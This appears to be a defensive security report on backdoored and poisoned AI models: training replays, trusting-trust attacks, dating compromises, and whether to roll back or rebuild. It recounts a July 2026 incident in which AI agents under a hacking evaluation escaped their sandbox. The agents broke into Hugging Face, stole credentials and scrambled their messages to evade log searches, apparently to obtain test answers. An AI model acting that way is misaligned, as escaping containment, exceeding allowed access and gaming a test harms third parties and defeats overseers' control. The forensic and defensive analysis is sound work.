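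Donaghy and colleagues correctly point out that their method can expose backdoors from undisclosed data. An auditor can be certain which documents the model was trained on, but their suggestion that the auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" goes too far. Somebody would still have to find the poison among the 332 million documents in Open-1B's collection. About four-fifths of the text comes from the web, and Gensyn relied mostly on the quality filters of the public datasets it combined. With the replay, investigators know that they are searching the right collection, and that a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document is free of its influence.

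A dishonest developer could also put the attack into the declared choices. For example, it could try many seeds, which change the order of the documents, and keep the run it liked best. A replay would confirm that the declared seed produced those weights, but couldn't reveal the rejected runs. Open-1B used the seed 42, which is less suspicious than an arbitrary long number because programmers traditionally use 42 as a joke.

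A replay also inherits any fault in its starting point. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so if that model has a backdoor, an auditor can replay every step perfectly and still certify a backdoored result. A full replay of pretraining depends on no earlier checkpoint, because it starts from random numbers that anyone can recompute. A developer could use such a replay to create the trusted original that a comparison of weights requires, but would have to repeat the whole run.

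### The compiler argument

An auditor who repeats the training with corrupted tools may get the same corrupted result. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into instructions for a machine. An attacker can corrupt it as follows:

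1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that it recognises the login program and secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles it.
2. The attacker adds a second rule, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both rules whenever it compiles that.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and restores the original, clean source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the compiler or the login program will now find nothing wrong. But compiling the clean compiler source with the installed compiler produces another corrupted compiler. Repeating the compilation doesn't help, because it produces the same corrupted file each time. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't create themselves, however carefully they inspect the source.

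David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in a 2005 paper and a later dissertation. It requires a second compiler, from an unrelated source:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source code specifies, but its bits will differ from the suspect's because a different compiler translated it.
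2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again. The result should now be exactly what an honest copy of the suspect compiler would produce from its own source.
3. Compare this result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If they match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same hidden trick, which would require an attacker to corrupt two unrelated tools in the same way. The second compiler can be slow and have other faults, as long as they don't affect this test. The method works only if compilation is deterministic, since otherwise an uncorrupted compiler could fail the comparison.

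Ordinary software projects already use independent rebuilding, which SLSA suggests as a defense against attacks like the one on SolarWinds. Hatta explains that Debian and other projects want reproducible builds so that users can detect a compromised build server. Similarly, replaying the training on clean machines would expose training code that someone altered only on the developer's cluster.

A corrupted library that both the developer and the auditors use is closer to Thompson's case. If somebody changed RepOps to slightly shift certain weights whenever it recognised a particular model, the original run and every replay would contain the same shift, and all the hashes would agree. Replaying on several kinds of hardware gives some protection, because a fault in NVIDIA's compiler alone would produce a mismatch with a replay on an Apple computer. It doesn't protect against a fault in the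 RepOps source code, which all the versions share.

Following Wheeler, a second team could write its own library and replay some of the training steps with it. The team would need a public description of the arithmetic that specifies even the order of every sum. The library could be slow, because auditors need it for only a few steps. Gensyn could help by publishing such a description, even if it kept its fast code secret. Until someone checks the run with an independent library, a matching replay of Open-1B is good evidence that nobody tampered with that particular run, but weaker evidence that nobody tampered with the tools behind it.

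The reply works less well when the tool is an AI model, such as one that filters the training documents. A compromised filter model can influence its successor much as Thompson's compiler did. An auditor who repeats the filtering with the same model will get the same result. If the auditor uses an unrelated model, the two will classify many documents differently even when neither is compromised, because no source code determines the right answer. The auditor can look for a suspicious pattern in the differences, such as one model consistently letting through code from a certain website, but can't expect the exact match that makes Wheeler's test conclusive.

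## How far back should one go when the start of the compromise is unknown?

Few developers will be able to replay a whole training run after an attack, so most will have to choose a checkpoint largely by its age. An older checkpoint is more likely to predate the attack, but restoring it discards more work. To make that tradeoff, the developer needs at least a rough idea of when the compromise began.

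### Narrowing down the date

Investigators can rarely find the exact start of a compromise, but they can often place it between the last time they have good evidence that the system was sound and the earliest harmful act they have found. Suppose an intruder's first known login was on 20 May, and complete access logs show that nobody unexpected got in before 2 April. The compromise then began during those seven weeks, so a checkpoint from March should predate it, but one from early May might not.

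A single malicious login can establish the later date. The earlier date is much harder to establish, because investigators need complete logs to show that nothing happened before it. Many companies delete old logs to save space, and some equipment never keeps any. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report from Google's incident-response business, describes espionage groups and insiders who stay hidden by using unmonitored edge devices, the routers and similar machines between a company's network and the internet.

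An intruder may also erase the logs. Missing entries for 3 to 5 May, for example, suggest that something happened on those days, but the intruder may have arrived long before then. Investigators will need a record from another system to find out when the intrusion began.

Hash histories can closely date a change to a stored file. If a company hashes its finished model every night, and the hash changes between 11 and 12 May, somebody altered the file within those 24 hours. This doesn't work during training, when the weights are supposed to change at every step. Investigators can instead compare each checkpoint's current hash with the one the training program recorded when it saved the file.

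Developers should identify old versions by hash rather than by name. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* describes an attack on Trivy, an open-source security scanner, in which the attacker could replace 76 of its version tags, the labels that tell users which code belongs to which release. The attacker couldn't replace the tag v0.35.0 because it was immutable. A developer who restored "the April version" by its label after such an attack might get whatever the attacker had put there.

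A repository's history can mislead investigators too. Git, which most software projects use to track changes, controls who may upload a change but doesn't check who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out that anyone can submit work under Elon Musk's name. The dates are just as easy to fake. Unless the developers signed their changes, investigators should rely on the server's record of uploads.

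Even without logs, investigators can date a direct edit to the weights by comparing neighbouring checkpoints, though this doesn't work for poisoning. Suppose the training settings let each step move a weight by at most about 0.0001. Over the 100 steps between two checkpoints, no weight should move by more than about 0.01. If several moved by 0.3, ordinary training couldn't have caused that, and somebody probably edited the weights in that interval.

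### Searching for the first version that shows the fault

If investigators know what sets off the fault, they can look for the oldest checkpoint that has it without testing every version. Suppose a company has 64 weekly checkpoints and the newest one is bad. Its investigators test number 32. If it shows the fault, they test number 16, and if not, number 48. Each test halves the remaining range, so six tests are enough. Programmers call this bisection and use it to find the change that introduced a bug.

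Bisection saves a lot of work when each test takes a lot of compute. A pretrained checkpoint may not show a backdoor until it has had some post-training, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so investigators may have to post-train a copy of each version before testing it.

However, one wrong test result can ruin the search. A backdoor that works in one attempt in ten will fail to appear in 32 attempts about 3 per cent of the time. If this happens on the first test, investigators will conclude that version 32 is clean, look only at later versions, and end up with a date that is too late. They can guard against this by testing several versions from before that date.

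Bisection also assumes that the fault stays once it appears. Backdoors can weaken during later training, so a version may pass while earlier and later ones fail. With only 64 checkpoints, it may be worth testing them all.

Even a perfect search finds only the first version that shows the fault, and earlier versions may already have been trained on poisoned documents. If the developer can identify those documents and recorded the batch order, it should return to a version saved before the model was trained on any of them.

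The search fails if nobody knows the trigger. The developer may know only that an intruder could write to the model store, or that a departing employee claimed to have tampered with the model. Every old version will probably pass an ordinary test, so passing won't help the developer choose among them. If the logs are gone as well, the developer has no firm date to go back to and has to work with probabilities.

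### What dwell-time figures can tell a developer

A natural starting point is how long intrusions usually last before somebody notices. Mandiant puts the global median for this dwell time at 14 days, up from 11 in the previous report. The figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

A month-old checkpoint may not be safe. Half of the intrusions lasted longer than 14 days, some of them far longer. Endigest, which publishes automated summaries of engineering articles, gives an average of 122 days for espionage and for cases where North Koreans got jobs as IT workers. If that is right, the attackers most likely to want a backdoor in an AI model stay hidden for about four months on average.

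Even the longer figure may not fit model tampering. Dwell times come only from intrusions that somebody discovered, so they leave out backdoors that nobody finds. Many ordinary intrusions also shorten the median because the attackers reveal themselves. Ransomware gangs do this when they lock a victim's files and demand money, whereas an attacker who has planted a backdoor has good reason to stay hidden.

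The figures also measure how long an intruder was inside a network. An intruder who edits the weights can leave the same day, and the model will stay compromised. Someone who poisons public web pages never enters the network. There appear to be no comparable figures for tampered models, and there are too few public cases to calculate reliable ones.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents escaped the test environment through a flaw in a package proxy, a server that was supposed to give them only approved software. OpenAI judged that they were looking for the answers to the test.

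Hugging Face could date this intrusion unusually well. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) reconstructs the attack by tracing the agents' movements from the two places where they entered. According to extracts skybrian (2026) posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent the first part of that time on other companies' systems. Dubach notes that they entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Also according to Dubach, the company later corrected its wording to distinguish the four and a half days of the whole campaign from the two and a half days inside its own network.

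The investigators could be this precise largely because of luck. While Hugging Face was working to stop the agents, it retrieved some of their logs from an outside server they had used as their base. Most victims never get records from the attacker's side. The investigators could then match the agents' logs with those from Hugging Face's own systems.

The company's own logs would have been much harder to use alone. The agents compressed and scrambled their messages, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The rest were in the logs too, but investigators found them only after working out the key. The first suspicious entry that a search turns up may therefore be later than the start of the intrusion.

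According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), an AI-based security agent connected the alerts from the company's tools during the attack, but the system didn't rate them as serious enough to call out staff, which delayed the response. If the company had needed to restore something, a version from 10 July would have predated the agents' entry. A rollback by date would have suited this attack because it was conspicuous and short, and the victim had logs from both sides. A covert edit to a model's weights might offer none of these advantages.

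### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, made two claims that are easy to confuse. The company said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. It also said that its software supply chain, meaning its published packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run), was "verified clean".

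Investigators verify that something is clean by comparing it with a reference. noze reports that the images and packages matched their expected digests (hashes). This comparison would reveal any change to a published file, even an unlogged one. The company also reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised changes, new branches or altered workflows.

When investigators report no evidence of tampering, they mean that they looked for signs and found none. The strength of that finding depends on how thoroughly they looked and whether tampering would have left signs. Neither noze nor ZenML mentions a check of the hosted models against reference hashes. The models were probably untouched, since the agents wanted test answers and the only customer content they are known to have opened was in five datasets. But this conclusion rests on the logs and on what the agents were trying to do.

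The difference mattered because the agents could have changed the company's software. They had stolen a credential that let them edit code in some internal repositories, and they used it to open a pull request (a proposed code change) to probe the automated build system. Dubach calls the company's statements "bounded findings". The agents may have been able to alter a package even though no altered package was released, and the report of no changes to the database covers only the machines the company examined.

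Even the claim about the supply chain depends on the date of the intrusion. The expected hashes are a good reference if the company recorded them before 11 July or kept them where the agents couldn't reach. If the intrusion had lasted a year, the company would have recorded many of those hashes while the intruder was already there, so a match would prove much less.

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines instead of trying to prove that every affected machine was clean, and it replaced the stolen credentials. According to ZenML, it also rebuilt its compromised core clusters from scratch as an extra precaution, and replaced credentials even for clusters that the agents hadn't directly accessed. This was sensible for servers, because a company can rebuild them fairly quickly from verified images. But rebuilding a large model means training it again, so the developer has to weigh that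 expense against the risk of restoring an old version.

### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented. A company discovers that an intruder has been able to edit its weights, but it has no logs to show since when. It thinks there is an even chance that the intrusion began in the last two months. If it began earlier than that, there is an even chance that it began in the two months before, and so on. The chance that a checkpoint a months old predates the intrusion is then:

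1 − 2^(−a/2)

The company also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that every version was poisoned from the start, for example by web pages in the pretraining data. It therefore multiplies each result by 0.9:

| Age of the checkpoint | Chance that it predates the intrusion | Chance that it is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 45% |
| 4 months | 75% | 67.5% |
| 6 months | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| 12 months | 98.4% | 88.6% |

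A checkpoint can have at most a 90 per cent chance of being clean, however old it is. Going back twelve months instead of six raises that chance by almost 10 percentage points, but going back further can raise it by at most another 1.4.

The two-month figure is the company's guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Using Mandiant's 14 days instead, the company would calculate a 95 per cent chance that a two-month-old checkpoint predates the intrusion. Using 122 days, it would calculate only 29 per cent. A company that suspects a foreign intelligence service should therefore go back much further than one that suspects an ordinary criminal.

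Now suppose the company has a test that catches 60 per cent of bad versions and never flags a clean one. Of 1,000 checkpoints like the four-month-old one, 675 would be clean and 325 bad. The test would catch 195 of the bad ones and pass the other 130. Of the 805 that pass, 675 are clean, so passing the test raises the chance that a checkpoint is clean from 67.5 to 84 per cent. Without a test, the company would have to go back about eight months to reach the same chance.

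Testing more of the old versions adds little if they all share a backdoor from the pretraining data. A test that misses the backdoor in one version will probably miss it in the others for the same reason, so five passes in a row are hardly better evidence than one.

### Rolling back or rebuilding

The company also has to consider costs. Suppose each month of lost progress costs 1 unit, and restoring a bad version costs L units, which covers the harm it does before somebody discovers the mistake. Before any test, the expected cost of going back a months is:

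a + L × (0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−a/2))

The part in brackets is the chance that the checkpoint is bad. Rebuilding the model costs 15 units and leaves a 2 per cent chance that the new model is bad too, so its expected cost is 15 + 0.02 × L.

With L at 20, the company does best by going back five months. The checkpoint has a 25.9 per cent chance of being bad, so the expected cost is 5 + 20 × 0.259, or about 10.2. Rebuilding would cost 15.4. The result changes as L rises:

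| Cost of restoring a bad version (L) | Best age to go back to | Expected cost of the rollback | Expected cost of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 months | 10.2 | 15.4 |
| 50 | 8 months | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 10 months | 22.8 | 17.0 |

Rebuilding becomes cheaper than rolling back when L exceeds about 51. The company doesn't have to know L exactly. If its estimates range from 10 to 40, it should roll back, and if they range from 70 to 200, it should rebuild. It needs to estimate the harm more carefully only if the estimates fall on both sides of 51.

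When L is 100, the 10 per cent chance of shared poison adds 10 units to the expected cost of a rollback, and the company can't reduce that by choosing an older checkpoint. Without that chance, going back ten months would cost about 13.1, less than rebuilding. The two options cost the same when the chance of shared poison is 4 per cent. When L is 20, rebuilding is cheaper only if that chance exceeds about 43 per cent. A company whose model does dangerous work therefore has much more reason to investigate its pretraining data before choosing between a rollback and a rebuild.

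Rebuilding comes out ahead in these figures partly because its remaining risk is set at only 2 per cent, which is reasonable only if the company can find the poison or train on different data. With L at 100 and a remaining risk of 10 per cent, rebuilding would cost 25 units, more than the rollback. At that value of L, rebuilding is worth choosing only if the company can get the risk below about 8 per cent.

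A good test can also make rollback the better choice. With L at 100, an eight-month-old checkpoint that passed the test would have a 6.9 per cent chance of being bad, and restoring it would cost about 14.9 units, against 17 for rebuilding. But this assumes the test detects old poison as well as it detects recent edits. If it catches 60 per cent of later tampering but none of the original poison, the same rollback costs about 20.7, and the company should still rebuild. Investigators should ask what kinds of backdoor a test has found before, as well as how many.

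L depends mainly on what the model does. For a chatbot that recommends films, it may be close to the cost of an apology and a second rollback. It could be much larger for a coding agent whose output is used in thousands of other programs, or for a model that selects military targets. If L were 1,000, the best rollback would cost about 119 units and rebuilding would cost 35, including 20 from the small remaining risk. With L that high, the company should ask whether it needs to run the model at all until it has better evidence.

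The company could also restore an old checkpoint for low-risk work while it trains a replacement. This keeps L small while the old version is in use, and the company can keep some services running during the months a rebuild might take.

The example leaves out an attacker who plans for the rollback. An intruder who learns that a company deletes its checkpoints after six months can plant a backdoor and wait seven months before using it. Every remaining checkpoint will then contain the backdoor, even though the company's formula gives the oldest one a 78.8 per cent chance of being clean. The company can make waiting less attractive by keeping a few much older checkpoints and not revealing which ones.

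### What to do before restoring anything

The automated rollbacks that the NSA guidance recommends work well after a faulty update, when the previous version is almost certainly sound. They are dangerous when nobody knows the date of an intrusion, because the program will probably restore the version just before the current one. In the invented example, a one-month-old checkpoint has only a 26 per cent chance of being clean. An operator can reduce the risk by limiting automatic rollbacks to baselines certified in advance and requiring a person to decide after a suspected attack.

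The operator has to close the attacker's route before restoring any version. Otherwise the attacker can edit the restored weights the same day, however old the checkpoint is. In Hugging Face's list of the steps it took, repairing the flaws that had let the agents in comes before removing their foothold, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. The company also tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters.

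Repairing the flaw that let an attacker in is often not enough. The agents had taken a key that let them make valid login tokens, so Hugging Face would have remained exposed if it had repaired only the dataset software. According to ZenML, the company replaced the signing keys, database passwords and network keys. It also stopped its clusters from sharing a single powerful credential, which had let the agents move between them.

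Before making these changes, the operator should save copies of the logs, the suspect weights and the affected machines' disks. Investigators will need them to date the compromise, and rebuilding a machine destroys the evidence on it. An intruder who notices the repairs may also start deleting evidence. If the model could hurt somebody in the meantime, the operator may have to disconnect it at once and accept that some evidence will be lost.

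An intruder may target the archive itself. Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that ransomware attackers increasingly go after backups, login services and the software that manages virtual machines, all of which a company needs for recovery. An operator shouldn't connect its only clean archive to a network that the intruder may still control. The operator can instead copy the chosen checkpoint to a newly built machine and compare its hash there with a hash stored elsewhere.

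Restoring an old version also brings back its flaws. A June copy of Hugging Face's dataset software would have contained no trace of the agents, but it would have had both flaws they used to get in. Restoring it would have made the same break-in possible again. The company needed to repair the flaws in the current software.

The older weights can have flaws of their own, such as a weakness to jailbreaks that later training fixed. An operator can sometimes limit the harm with filters around the model, but filters cost money and don't catch everything. In the invented example, suppose these old flaws add half a unit of cost for every month the company goes back. With L at 20, the best age falls from five months to four, and the expected cost rises from 10.2 to 12.5. The company would then accept a higher risk that its checkpoint is compromised, because it would know more about the old flaws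 than about the backdoor.
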